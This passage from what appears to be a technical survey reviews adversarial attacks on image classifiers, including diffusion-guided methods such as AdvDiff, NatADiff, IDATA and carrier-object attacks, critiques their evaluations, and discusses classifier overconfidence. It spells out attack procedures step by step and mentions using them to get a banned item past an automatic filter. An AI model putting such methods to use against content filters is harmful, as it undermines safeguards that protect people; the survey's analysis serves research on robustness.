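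Zhang, Zhang and Wischik prove that Langevin sampling, applied to the distance-plus-loss objective, produces draws from the product. They don't prove the same of L-BFGS, PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack, so their theorem doesn't unify all attacks.

The formula also preserves an image's meaning only as well as p_dis captures it. A Gaussian gives a fairly high density to Tramèr and colleagues' slightly altered 3, which people read as a 5. If a fitted model's training images included upside-down digits, a 6 could become a 9 and still count as similar.

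### Handwritten digits

For MNIST, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik represent p_dis with an energy-based model, a network that assigns each image an energy E(x) and a probability proportional to exp(−E(x)). They train one model per original digit on altered copies of that digit. The alterations include shifts, rotations and smooth distortions, which they make by randomly moving the 25 control points of a grid and bending the image to follow. Langevin sampling then uses the gradients of both the energy and the victim's loss.

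The victim is Mądry and colleagues' design with adversarial training. Samples from its p_vic alone look like clear digits, whereas samples from an ordinarily trained version look like vague ones. An attack that pushes hard towards the robust victim's target class can therefore leave a visible trace of the target digit. To limit this, the attack uses the Carlini–Wagner loss, which drops to zero once the target class scores as high as any other class.

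For each attack, they made 1,800 targeted images from 20 originals of each digit, using every wrong digit as a target. They tuned each attack so that people would still recognise the original digit in about 90% of the images, and five annotators checked this. The comparison includes PGD, the product with a Gaussian p_dis, and stAdv, which bends an image instead of changing its colour values. The figures are percentages.

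| Measure | PGD | Gaussian p_dis | stAdv | Fitted p_dis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People see the original digit | 88.4 | 89.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 |
| Fools the victim | 25.3 | 30.2 | 29.4 | 100.0 |
| Fools the same design, ordinary training | 15.1 | 17.4 | 16.3 | 61.4 |
| Fools a residual network, ordinary training | 10.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 24.3 |
| Fools a residual network, adversarial training | 7.2 | 8.8 | 11.5 | 18.5 |
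| Fools Wong and Kolter's certified classifier | 10.7 | 12.3 | 20.8 | 39.2 |

The 100% success rate results from selection. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik drew many images from the product and discarded all that failed to fool the victim. They ranked the rest by a second classifier's probability for the original digit, kept the top share, and from those chose the images with the lowest energy. The other attacks' results include their failures.

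This also affects the transfer figures. If every PGD image that fooled the ordinarily trained version of the design had also fooled the victim, discarding the images that failed against the victim would have raised PGD's transfer rate from 15.1% to 60%, about the same as the fitted model's 61.4%. On the ordinarily trained residual network, the rate would have risen to 40%, well above the fitted model's 24.3%. These are upper limits, and people may no longer see the original digit in some of the surviving PGD images. Still, the table can't separate the benefit of a better p_dis from the benefit of selection.

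The evidence is stronger for the images' quality. All of the fitted model's images fool the victim, and people see the original digit in 92.6% of them. At most 25.3% of PGD's images meet both conditions. Selecting images this way makes the comparison uneven, but it is realistic because an attacker who needs only some good images can discard the rest.

### Photographs

For ImageNet, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik fine-tuned a pretrained diffusion model on each original photograph and used it as p_dis, adding the victim's gradient during the denoising steps. They made untargeted images from 1,000 photographs without people, using ResNet-50 as the victim, and compared their attack with four others that alter colours. Annotators saw each original beside its attacked version and had ten seconds to pick the altered one. The first column gives the percentage of pairs in which they chose wrongly, so 50%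 would mean they couldn't tell. The last column averages over eight other classifiers, three of them adversarially trained in some form.

| Attack | People misled | Fools ResNet-50 | Fools other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 2.6 | 94.2 | 66.2 |
| cAdv | 16.9 | 93.3 | 55.2 |
| ACE | 11.2 | 91.2 | 49.9 |
| ColorFool | 6.7 | 90.4 | 50.3 |
| Diffusion p_dis, c = 5 | 31.2 | 84.5 | 51.6 |
| Diffusion p_dis, c = 10 | 28.3 | 88.4 | 55.9 |
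| Diffusion p_dis, c = 20 | 25.4 | 91.3 | 59.6 |

The last three rows show the trade-off the formula predicts. As c rises, the images fool more classifiers and fewer people. At c = 20, the attack transfers better than three of the colour attacks and also misleads more people. NCF transfers even better, but people spot its images almost every time.

Annotators picked out the altered photograph 69% to 75% of the time, so the images that Zhang, Zhang and Wischik describe as minimally detectable are hard to detect only in comparison with the colour attacks. The annotators also judged only how realistic the photographs looked, not what they showed. An attack can change the object without making the photograph look edited, or leave visible edits while the original object stays recognisable. These results therefore don't establish how many of the errors meet the definition of an unrestricted adversarial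 example.

### From one image to a subject

The formula also allows p_dis to cover more than one image. *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) fits it to a set of images of one subject, called a concept, such as a particular corgi in different poses and places. An adversarial image must show the same corgi, but the pose, viewpoint or background may be new. With only one image in the set, the attack reduces to the earlier one.

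They expect this to help because p_dis and p_vic overlap more. To measure how far apart two distributions are, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), which is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over draws from p. It is zero if the distributions are identical and large if p often produces images that are very improbable under q. Their theorem takes a distance distribution of the form

q(x) ∝ exp(−β·D(x, μ)),

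where μ is the centre and a smaller β means a wider spread. The rate at which the divergence changes with β is

average of D(x, μ) under p − average of D(x, μ) under q.

Let p be the victim distribution. If images from p lie further from the centre on average than images from q, the rate is positive, and widening q reduces KL(p‖q).

If p is a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 1, and q is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the divergence is 12.5. Widening q lowers the divergence to 2.0 at a variance of 9 and to its minimum of 1.6 at 26, where the two average squared distances are equal. The divergence then rises again, to 1.9 at a variance of 100. The theorem puts no condition on what the images show, so a p_dis wide enough to include other dogs, or cats, could also lower the divergence.

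The theorem describes a distribution that spreads out around a fixed centre. Replacing one photograph with a varied set also changes the distribution's shape and centre, so Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues also estimated the change in divergence directly. Their estimates use the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(p_dis‖p_vic), which the theorem doesn't cover. For all 26 subjects, the average estimate over 30 target classes was between 219 and 12,402 lower with the set of images than with one image. For four subjects, the reported spread was larger than the average difference.

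Most of the measured difference in KL(p_dis‖p_vic) probably comes from the average of log p_dis(x), which doesn't depend on the victim. Up to a constant, the KL divergence is this average plus c times the victim's average loss. A model fitted to one photograph concentrates its probability on very few images, which makes the first term large. At c = 30, the value in the attack experiments, the second term alone could produce a difference of 5,000 only if the average losses differed by 167. The victim's average probability for the target would then have to change by a factor of about 10⁷².

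### The concept experiment

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues took their 26 subjects from DreamBooth, a collection of 30 animals, toys and everyday objects with a few photographs of each. For each subject, they fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion XL on the photographs, had GPT-4o write varied prompts, and generated 30 more images. They then fine-tuned a second diffusion model on the enlarged set and used this model as p_dis.

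With 30 target classes per subject, each attack produced 780 images. For each image, the single-image and concept attacks both drew ten samples and kept the one on which ResNet-50, the model under attack, ranked the target class highest. If several samples tied, a conservative rule chose the one with the lowest target probability, and an aggressive rule chose the one with the highest. Five annotators then voted on whether each result showed the same item as the original. DiffAttack, an earlier attack that edits one image through a diffusion model, is the strongest of the other methods compared.

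| Attack | Target label from ResNet-50 | People see the same item |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 84.2% | 75.8% |
| Single image | 59.2% | 80.4% |
| Concept, conservative | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Concept, aggressive | 97.8% | 88.1% |

The concept attack also succeeded more often than the single-image attack on four other victim classifiers, by 22 to 46 percentage points. On one of them, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the concept attack succeeded 94.2% of the time and the single-image attack 61.3%.

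The errors were largely specific to the victim classifier. Other classifiers gave the conservative images the target label in at most 0.3% of cases and the aggressive ones in at most 2.8%. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues explain this with the same formula. The samples concentrate where p_dis overlaps the victim's distribution, and another classifier may assign little probability there. Adding visible features of the target class would help the images fool other classifiers, but the images would show less of the original subject.

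### Is the comparison fair?

Some attackers do have this wider choice of images. Someone who wants to get an advertisement for a banned item past an automatic filter needs a picture of that item, but the background and viewpoint hardly matter. A new image that shows the item clearly would suit them better than a distorted version of an existing photograph.

The comparison is an uneven test of which method attacks better. The single-image attack has to stay close to one photograph, while the concept attack can choose among many scenes. Annotators were told to judge the item's shape and colour and to overlook differences in accessories, so a new scene was only a small disadvantage for the concept attack. On CLIP, an automatic measure of similarity to the original image, the single-image attack scored higher, at 0.858 against 0.828 for the conservative concept attack. The concept attack also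 had more data and far more computing time. Fitting its p_dis took about eight hours per subject on one H100 processor, after 20 minutes of generating images, whereas the single-image version took 20 minutes in all. Equal time would not have fixed the imbalance, because longer training on one photograph would have ruined the single-image model.

The results for different numbers of samples suggest that the choice of image might matter. With one sample instead of ten, the single-image attack succeeded 26.0% of the time and the concept attack 81.4%. If every attempt had an independent 26% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. The single-image attack reached only 59.2% with ten samples, so it must fail repeatedly on the same combinations of photograph and target.

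A fairer test would let the single-image attack spread its ten attempts over ten photographs of the subject. If that made the attempts more independent, its success rate could come close to the concept attack's 97.8%. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues don't report such a test. The concept attack would still lead when each attack gets only one attempt, because the single-image attack could then use only one photograph.

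They also report no control in which the diffusion model generates images of the subject without guidance from the victim. The victim would misclassify some of those images too, especially as the subjects include seven dogs and the targets include four dog breeds. But only 28 of the 780 combinations pair a dog with a dog breed, and an unguided image would seldom get one particular wrong label out of 1,000. The control matters more for the claim about quality, because it would show how much of the 96.5% agreement comes from the generator and how much the attack lowers agreement.

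### Pushing the two distributions apart

If a larger overlap helps the attacker, a defender should want a smaller one, and Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir base a training method on this idea. They measure success by probabilistic robustness, the chance that a random draw from p_dis, here a Gaussian around the original, keeps the correct label. They prove a lower bound on this chance that rises with KL(p_dis‖p_vic) − log Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in p_vic add up to one.

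When the limit is written out, the divergence and log Z combine so that only the average loss under p_dis depends on the classifier. The classifier can give a wrong label only if it assigns the correct class a probability of at most one half, which means a cross-entropy of at least 0.69. So if the average loss on noisy copies of an image is 0.069, at most a tenth of the copies can be mislabeled.

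Maximising the limit thus means minimising the average loss on randomly perturbed images. The training program draws images from the untargeted p_adv, which favours high losses, and then weights each by exp(−c₂·loss) to cancel that bias. With only a few draws per image, the cancellation is incomplete and training still concentrates on high-loss images. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir report consistent gains in probabilistic robustness, which is a weaker property than resistance to attack because an attack needs only one error, however rare. For example, training on random noise gave Goodfellow and colleagues' network little protection against their one-step attack.

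## Steering a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues fine-tune a diffusion model on each subject before they attack. An attacker can skip that step by asking a ready-made diffusion model for an image of one class, such as a tiger, and using the victim classifier's gradient to steer the generation towards another label, such as "toilet paper". In principle, the image doesn't have to stay close to an original photograph.

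### One guided step

Putting the diffusion network's noise estimate e into the mixing formula xₜ = α(t)·x₀ + β(t)·noise gives a guess at the clean image:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − β(t)·e) / α(t).

This is Tweedie's formula. With a perfect network, x̂₀ is the average of all the clean images that could have produced xₜ, so it is blurred at first and sharpens as the noise falls. The attacker uses it because most victim classifiers have never trained on noisy images. One guided step runs as follows:

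1. Estimate the noise e in xₜ for the requested class.
2. Compute the clean guess x̂₀.
3. Pass x̂₀ to the victim and take the logarithm of its probability for the target label.
4. Compute the gradient g of that logarithm with respect to xₜ.
5. Replace e with e − s·β(t)·g, where s sets the strength of the guidance.
6. Take the usual denoising step with the new estimate.

Step 5 adds whatever makes the target label less likely to the noise estimate, so the denoising step removes more of it. For example, if a colour value is 0.5, with α = 0.8, β = 0.6 and a noise estimate of 0.3, the clean guess is (0.5 − 0.18)/0.8 = 0.4. If s·g is 0.1, the noise estimate falls to 0.24 and the clean guess rises to 0.445. If the next noise level has α = 0.9 and β = 0.436, a deterministic step computes 0.9·x̂₀ + 0.436·e, which gives 0.491 without guidance and 0.505 with it.

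Other samplers draw the next image at random from a normal distribution with variance σ². Guidance then moves the mean by s·σ²·g, just as the mean moved by cSw for a Gaussian p_dis and a linear victim score. Many current diffusion models denoise a compressed latent version of the image. For these models, the attacker decodes the clean guess before step 3 and passes the gradient back through the decoder.

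### AdvDiff

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, gave this kind of attack a probabilistic form. It uses the score, the gradient of an image's log-probability, which shows how to change each colour value to make the image more probable. The diffusion network supplies the score as −e/β(t). If the requested class y and the target label y′ are independent given the image, their probabilities multiply and their scores add. Collins and colleagues write AdvDiff's score as

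−(1/β(t))·[ω·e(xₜ, y) + (1 − ω)·e(xₜ)] + s·∇log p(y′ | xₜ).

Here e(xₜ, y) is the noise estimate with the class label, e(xₜ) is the estimate without it, and ω weights their difference. The first part comes from p_dis in the product formula, and the second from p_vic.

AdvDiff gives the victim the noisy image itself instead of the clean guess. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this makes guidance ineffective early on, when the image is too noisy for the victim to classify, so they add a second kind of guidance. After finishing an image, the program computes the victim's gradient on it, adds this gradient to the starting noise, and generates again, up to ten times on MNIST and five on ImageNet. The justification for this second step is weak because it approximates the victim's output on the starting noise by a straight line from its output on the finished image, and those two inputs are very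 far apart.

On MNIST, AdvDiff fooled an ordinarily trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, 94.2% of the time and an adversarially trained one 88.6% of the time. Song and colleagues' latent search fooled the ordinary network 88.5% of the time and the adversarially trained one 79.4%, while PGD's rates were 99.8% and 25.6%. The adversarially trained network's defence was not strong, since Dai and colleagues give PGD's bound as only 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' network misclassified only about 10% of digits under a bound of 0.3, about ten times as large.

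They also asked 20 people to pick out images that showed a different digit from the one requested. People did so in 102 of 1,000 judgements for AdvDiff and 425 of 1,000 for the GAN search. In Song and colleagues' own study of certified classifiers, the majority failed to see the intended digit in only 11% to 13% of images, so the GAN attack in this comparison may have been a poor version of theirs.

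Training on AdvDiff's digits gave limited protection. It raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 7.9% to 32.0% under AdvDiff and from 0.7% to 16.8% under PGD. Training on PGD images instead raised accuracy to 13.5% under AdvDiff and 79.2% under PGD.

The table compares AdvDiff with earlier attacks on ImageNet. The first three columns give success rates in percent. DiffPure is a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which should also remove small perturbations. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) here compares the features that a standard classifier extracts from generated and real images. It is lower when the two sets of images are more alike.

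| Attack | ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with DiffPure | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 95.1 | 56.2 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 0.5 |
| GAN search with BigGAN | 96.8 | 81.5 | 40.1 | 25.4 | 11.2 |
| AdvDiffuser | 95.4 | 90.6 | 28.9 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| AdvDiff, targeted | 99.8 | 92.4 | 41.6 | 16.2 | 9.2 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5 | 94.5 | 75.2 | 22.8 | 9.6 |

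AdvDiffuser, another attack from 2023, inserts PGD-style steps between the denoising steps. Dai and colleagues argue that such steps disturb the diffusion process, whereas AdvDiff's guidance follows from Bayes' rule. Consistent with this, targeted AdvDiff has an FID of 16.2, close to the 12.3 that the same diffusion model achieves without an attack. But AdvDiffuser is untargeted, so it is fairer to compare it with untargeted AdvDiff, and the FID gap between those two is small. Dai and colleagues also used their own implementation of AdvDiffuser rather than the original code.

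The untargeted version pushes the image away from its requested class, so the result might no longer show that class. For ImageNet, nobody checked by eye whether the images still matched their labels.

### When the attack shrinks to a small perturbation

Classifier guidance began as a way to generate better images of a requested class, using a classifier trained specially on noisy images. Collins and colleagues regard that training as a form of adversarial training. Two research groups they cite reported in 2024 that with an ordinary classifier, the images look coherent and the classifier assigns them the desired label, but they don't show the desired class.

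Their explanation is that the process finds the easiest compromise between two forces. The diffusion model pulls the image towards realistic pictures, and the classifier pulls it towards the nearest region with the target label. For a classifier that is not robust, that region is usually a tiny perturbation away. The image is therefore an ordinary generated tiger plus a faint pattern, so the supposedly unrestricted attack becomes a bounded attack on a generated picture. In the two-number digit example, a realistic model heavily penalised a faint checkerboard, but a pattern spread over 150,528 colour values can be faint enough to incur little penalty and still change the label.

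Dai and colleagues describe nearly the same thing as an advantage. They class AdvDiff as unrestricted, yet they say its images are about as good as the underlying diffusion model's because it makes "imperceptible perturbations". In their example, AdvDiff changes a picture of a mushroom faintly, mainly along the outline. Its similarity score of 0.96, where 1 means identical, also suggests that the changes are small. That score is hard to rely on, because AutoAttack scores 0.21 even though its changes stay within 8/255.

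Collins and colleagues got better evidence by having ResNet-50 average its probabilities over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of each image, which disrupts finely tuned patterns. PGD's success rate fell from 99.4% to 14.5%, and AdvDiff's fell from 99.6% to 35.2% with random targets. When the target was a class similar to the requested one, AdvDiff still succeeded 65.8% of the time, so some of those images probably contained more than a finely tuned pattern.

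The timing of the guidance may also explain part of the collapse. Collins and colleagues applied AdvDiff's guidance only in the last fifth of the noise schedule. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *IDATA* that early denoising steps determine what an image shows and late ones fill in detail. Late guidance can therefore change little except detail, whichever classifier supplies the gradient.

### NatADiff

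Collins and colleagues designed NatADiff to produce visible changes instead. It gives the victim the clean guess x̂₀, which allows guidance to start much earlier, with 70% of the noise schedule remaining. It also transforms the clean guess in several ways and averages the victim's logits across these versions before computing the gradient. A fragile pattern that works for one crop tends to fail for another, so averaging largely cancels its contribution but preserves that of a visible feature of the target class. NatADiff then scales the gradient to length 1.

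The second remedy, boundary guidance, doesn't use the victim at all. The diffusion network makes one noise estimate for the requested class, one for a prompt that names both classes, such as "toilet paper and tiger", and one without a prompt. Let v₁ be the first estimate minus the third, and v₂ the second minus the third. NatADiff's noise estimate, before the victim's gradient is added, is

e(xₜ) + (1 − μ)·ω·v₁ + μ·ρ·v₂.

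With ω and ρ both at 7.5 and μ at 0.2, the tiger prompt gets a weight of 6 and the joint prompt 1.5. To repair damage from the steering, the program repeatedly adds noise back in the middle of the process and denoises again. If the image still doesn't fool the classifier, the program makes up to four more attempts, usually with stronger guidance.

The table shows the results when ResNet-50 supplied the gradient. The transfer column averages only the eight other classifiers, whereas Collins and colleagues include ResNet-50 in their averages. "Similar" targets are the classes whose names are closest to the requested one according to CLIP, a model that relates text to images. The last two columns give the FID to ordinary ImageNet photographs and to ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues' natural adversarial examples.

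| Attack | Fools ResNet-50 | Transfer | FID, ordinary photographs | FID, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4 | 7.3 | – | – |
| DiffAttack | 92.5 | 41.6 | 64.1 | 76.8 |
| ACA | 78.8 | 49.6 | 65.0 | 77.9 |
| AdvDiff, random target | 99.6 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| AdvDiff, similar target | 99.9 | 38.9 | 50.2 | 92.7 |
| NatADiff, random target | 96.9 | 51.8 | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar target | 99.3 | 64.3 | 51.4 | 95.9 |

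NatADiff's images transfer better than AdvDiff's, and the errors they cause are less fragile. With random targets, they still fooled ResNet-50 85.7% of the time after the averaging over transformed copies. Two older adversarially trained classifiers were not especially resistant, with error rates of 55.3% and 58.9%. NatADiff takes 103 seconds to make an image, compared with 13.5 for AdvDiff.

NatADiff's images resemble natural errors only when the target class is chosen at random. The attack transfers best when the target is similar to the true class, but the images then have a worse FID to ImageNet-A than AdvDiff's. DiffAttack and ACA, which use a diffusion model to alter existing photographs, come as close to ImageNet-A as NatADiff does. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the photographs those attacks start from, but the unaltered photographs have an FID of 94.7, so the attacks must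 have brought them closer. Lower image quality may partly explain this, since the three attacks closest to ImageNet-A are also among the furthest from ordinary photographs.

When the gradient came from ViT-H, a large vision transformer, and the targets were random, transfer reached 70.0%. Collins and colleagues attribute some of that to visible artefacts, which mislead any classifier.

#### What each remedy adds

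Without the transformations, NatADiff's transfer rate with random targets falls from 51.8% to 42.4%. Without boundary guidance, the step that mixes in features of the target class, it falls to 46.7%, which is still 15 points above AdvDiff. Most of NatADiff's advantage therefore comes from the transformations, the earlier start and the repeated denoising, and only about five points come from boundary guidance.

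Stronger boundary guidance transfers better still, reaching 65.9% at μ = 0.5. But at such settings, Collins and colleagues saw some images with objects of both classes and others with only the target. They kept μ at 0.2 to avoid this. They then asked 22 people about 60 images each, drawn from 148 easily recognised classes. People saw the requested class in 91% of cases, the target in 7% and neither in 2%.

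#### How much of the transfer comes from the attack?

Collins and colleagues count any wrong label as a success, even when the attack has a target, so their success figures include images that a classifier would have mislabelled anyway. For generated images, these seem to make up a large share of the successes. With the weakest guidance they tried, on 50 images, ViT-H, which supplied the gradient, mislabelled 30%, and the other eight classifiers mislabelled 28.5% on average. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generated these images, doesn't always draw what an ImageNet label means.

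The results for AdvDiff fit this reading. Its images fooled other classifiers 31.4% of the time, compared with 7.3% for PGD, which suggests that its changes are less fragile than PGD's. Dai and colleagues found that targeted AdvDiff transferred less with a diffusion model that takes ImageNet labels directly (20.5% on ResNet-152 and 14.9% on Inception v3) than with Stable Diffusion (32.1% and 35.0%).

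If 30% of the generated images would be mislabelled without any attack, then NatADiff would have fooled other classifiers on about 31% of the remaining images with random targets and 49% with similar targets, and AdvDiff with random targets on 2%. ACA starts from photographs, and the other classifiers mislabel 5.7% of those without an attack, so its figure would be 47%. NatADiff's clear lead over ACA would almost disappear with similar targets and become a deficit with random ones. The 30% is a rough guess, because the weakly guided images already included some boundary guidance. A control group of unguided images would give the actual rate.

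### A single change carried through the denoising steps

Pan and colleagues' attack, IDATA, avoids fragile patterns in another way. It takes an existing picture, adds noise to its latent version up to some step, and adds one change to the noisy latent. It then finishes denoising, passes the resulting image to a surrogate classifier, and follows the gradient back through every denoising step to improve the change. AdvDiff-style guidance makes a new adjustment at each denoising step, whereas IDATA repeatedly refines the same change using signed gradient steps, as in iterative FGSM.

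IDATA uses a wavelet transform to restrict this change to the low frequencies of the latent, which hold broad shapes and colours. In the simplest such transform, neighbouring values of 10 and 14 become an average of 12 and a half-difference of 2. Raising only the average by 1 gives 11 and 15, which keeps the fine contrast between them the same.

Following a gradient through many steps normally means storing every intermediate latent, which limits earlier attacks to the last few steps. IDATA uses two coupled copies of the latent and steps that can run exactly backwards, so the program can recompute the intermediate latents when it needs them. Part of each denoising step mixes the copies: with a mixing constant of 0.9, values u = 2 and v = 1 become

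a = 0.9·2 + 0.1·1 = 1.9 and b = 0.9·1 + 0.1·1.9 = 1.09.

Working backwards gives v = (1.09 − 0.1·1.9)/0.9 = 1 and u = (1.9 − 0.1·1)/0.9 = 2. The memory needed for these latents no longer grows with the number of steps, so the attack can start earlier, where a change can affect the picture's content. It still can't generate a new scene, as AdvDiff and NatADiff can, because it begins with an existing picture.

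### Adding an object to absorb the change

Strong guidance can distort the subject of an image. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends the concept-based attack by adding a second object, the carrier, to the background. The attack can then make its changes there instead of in the subject.

The argument depends on how the program scales the gradient. At each step it divides the whole gradient by its root-mean-square size, so the total update has a fixed length however steep the gradient is. Write S, C and R for the lengths of the gradient in the subject, the carrier and the rest of the image. The subject's share of the update's length is

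S / √(S² + C² + R²).

If S = 3 and there is no carrier and no gradient elsewhere, the share is 1. Adding a carrier with C = 4 reduces it to 3/√(9 + 16) = 0.6, so the subject changes 40% less in that step. With C = 1, it changes 5% less.

Jiang and colleagues prove that adding any carrier with a nonzero gradient reduces the subject's update if the gradients in the subject and the rest of the image stay the same. This condition may not hold in practice, because a new object may change how the classifier responds to the whole scene. The theorem also covers only a single step, not the finished image, and an attacker can cancel the reduction by raising the guidance strength.

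#### The experiment

Jiang and colleagues combined 20 subjects with 30 target classes, making 600 pairs, and attacked ResNet-50. They tried three kinds of carrier. For the target "ambulance", a non-target carrier is a minivan, a target carrier is an ambulance, and a hybrid carrier is a minivan that should take on some features of an ambulance.

They also tried three ways of building the image. The composite version generates a background with the carrier and pastes the subject onto it. The inpainted version repaints the background around the subject. Both then add some noise to the finished image and remove it with guidance from the victim classifier's gradient. The joint version applies this guidance while repainting the background.

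All values in the table are percentages. The middle column shows how often ResNet-50 ranked the target among its five most likely labels before any attack. These values were calculated from the number of images that Jiang and colleagues excluded from a stricter test. The last column shows the average share of attacked images for which other classifiers ranked the target in their top five.

| Version | Carrier | ResNet-50 gives the target label | Target in ResNet-50's top five before the attack | Target in others' top five after it |
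|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carrier | None | 93.3 | – | 2.2 |
| Composite | Non-target | 96.5 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Composite | Hybrid | 98.3 | 6.3 | 15.2 |
| Composite | Target | 98.0 | 25.0 | 34.2 |
| Inpainted | Non-target | 95.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Inpainted | Target | 99.7 | 46.3 | 52.1 |
| Joint | Non-target | 29.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| Joint | Target | 74.2 | 46.7 | 55.1 |

The carrier helps preserve the subject's appearance. When Jiang and colleagues made the guidance ten times as strong, the attacks succeeded on every pair, with or without a carrier. Visual similarity between the subject before and after the attack, where 1 means identical, was 0.79 without a carrier and 0.93 for composites with a target carrier. It was 0.98 for inpainted images, but that score matches the one at normal strength to four decimal places, so it may be a copying error.

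They also adapted NatADiff to the same subjects. It produced the target label on ResNet-50 for only 31.8% of pairs, and other classifiers ranked the target in their top five for 19.3%. With strong guidance, it succeeded on 98.8% of pairs, but the program that looks for the subject found it both before and after the attack in just 51%.

The improvement in transfer is harder to credit to the attack. Across the rows, the last column rises with the middle one. Other classifiers put "ambulance" in their top five mostly when the picture contains a real ambulance, and ResNet-50 often did so before the attack began. With an inpainted minivan, transfer is 3.0%, barely above the 2.2% without a carrier. On ResNet-50, the attack clearly does more than add an object. It put the target in the top five for 99.7% of the 322 images that had an inpainted target carrier but did not yet have the target in the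 top five.

Jiang and colleagues also painted over the carrier in 1,130 composites that ResNet-50 had given the target label. This changed the label in 52.8% of them. In the others, the rest of the picture was enough to keep the wrong label.

### Is the target label wrong?

In a photograph of a dog with a school bus behind it, "school bus" is a poor description but not a false one. Jiang and colleagues had three annotators choose the main subject of each image from four labels, one of which was the target. The majority chose the intended subject in 5,398 of 5,400 images. This shows that the carrier stays secondary, but the annotators were not asked whether the target was also in the picture.

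Their second theorem makes the difficulty plain. It concerns transfer and assumes an ideal classifier whose probabilities reflect what an image really contains. Let γ be the ideal probability of the target minus that of the next likeliest class, and let κ be a limit on how far real classifiers differ from the ideal on average, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If γ is positive, the share of real classifiers that choose the target label is at least

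1 − 2κ/γ².

With κ = 0.02 and γ = 0.4, at least 75% do so. But a positive γ means that the ideal classifier assigns the target label, so the guarantee covers only images for which the target label is correct by the theorem's own standard.

Whether a label counts as an error under the definition f(x) ≠ o(x) depends on the question put to the oracle. "School bus" is an error if the task is to name the main subject, but not if the task is to name anything in the picture. ImageNet's single-label format doesn't settle which task applies when an image contains two objects. Some subjects, such as the poop emoji, also have no exact ImageNet class, so "school bus" may be the best available label if there is a bus in the background. Brown and colleagues' contest would exclude such ambiguous pictures.

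Whether a target carrier works as an attack also depends on its use. Someone trying to get a banned item past a filter can succeed with one if the filter reports only the harmless object beside the item. A filter that checks for every object separately would still detect the banned item unless the attack also hid it.

NatADiff's images fall somewhere in between. A tiger with a papery texture is still a tiger, and real photographs can mislead classifiers through similar cues. But Collins and colleagues let people choose only the requested class, the target class or neither, so a picture containing both a tiger and a roll of toilet paper could count towards the 91%. Asking about each class separately would show how many images contain both.

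## How confident classifiers are when they are wrong

A success rate counts wrong labels but doesn't measure how confident the classifier was in them. Confidence matters when people use it to decide which answers to check. They would probably check a wrong answer given with 40% confidence, but they would not check GoogLeNet's "gibbon" at 99.3%.

### Why confidence grows during training

Softmax only compares the listed classes, so confidence depends on the gaps between their logits. Multiplying the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0 by ten raises the confidence from 67% to over 99.99%, even though the ranking of the classes and the evidence in the picture stay the same.

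Training can encourage this growth. If the class with the highest logit is correct, multiplying the three logits by ten cuts the cross-entropy loss from 0.4 to 0.00005. If the second class is correct, the loss rises from 1.4 to 10. Larger logits therefore raise the loss for a network that still makes many mistakes on its training pictures, but lower it for one that makes almost none. Guo and colleagues use this to explain why larger networks tend to be more overconfident. Such networks can classify nearly every training picture correctly, and further training then lowers the loss by raising confidence.

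Late in training on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, a 110-layer ResNet got better at choosing labels but worse at estimating probabilities. Its error on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss got worse. Its expected calibration error was 12.7%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a much older five-layer design.

Temperature scaling removes most of this error by dividing every logit by one number, T, chosen on held-out pictures. With T = 10, logits of 20, 10 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0 again. Scaling doesn't change the predicted label, but it reduces the ResNet's calibration error from 12.7% to 1.0% and that of an ImageNet ResNet-152 from 5.5% to 1.9%. However, T only corrects the average confidence on pictures like the held-out ones. With two classes, scaling also keeps pictures in the same order of confidence, so if the classifier was more confident in a wrong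 answer than in a right one, it still is.

Classifiers in recent work are still often highly confident. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) measured this in *ADS-C*, while studying how to stop attackers from copying a classifier by training a surrogate on its output probabilities. The table shows medians over all test pictures, and the lead is the gap between the two highest logits.

| Classifier and data | Classes | Median confidence | Median lead | Pictures with a lead below 1 |
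|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 10 | over 99.999% | 14.4 | 2.4% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 99.96% | 8.3 | 9.4% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 99.4% | 5.5 | 13.4% |

A lead of 14.4 makes the top class about 1.8 million times as probable as the runner-up. Ullah and Khojasteh conclude that confidence depends on the quality of the model and not on the number of classes, since the Tiny-ImageNet classifier is more confident than the CIFAR-100 one despite having twice as many classes. Three classifiers on three datasets are weak evidence for that. The medians also include correct answers, so they show extreme confidence but not how often confident answers are wrong. If the CIFAR-10 classifier were well calibrated, fewer than one in 100,000 of the answers it gives with more than 99.999% confidence would be wrong.

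One defence against copying a classifier changes the probabilities that a service returns, but never enough to change the top label. A copy trained on the altered probabilities loses between 13.3 and 29.6 percentage points of accuracy. The altered probabilities may also be less useful to users for spotting errors.

### Far from the training data

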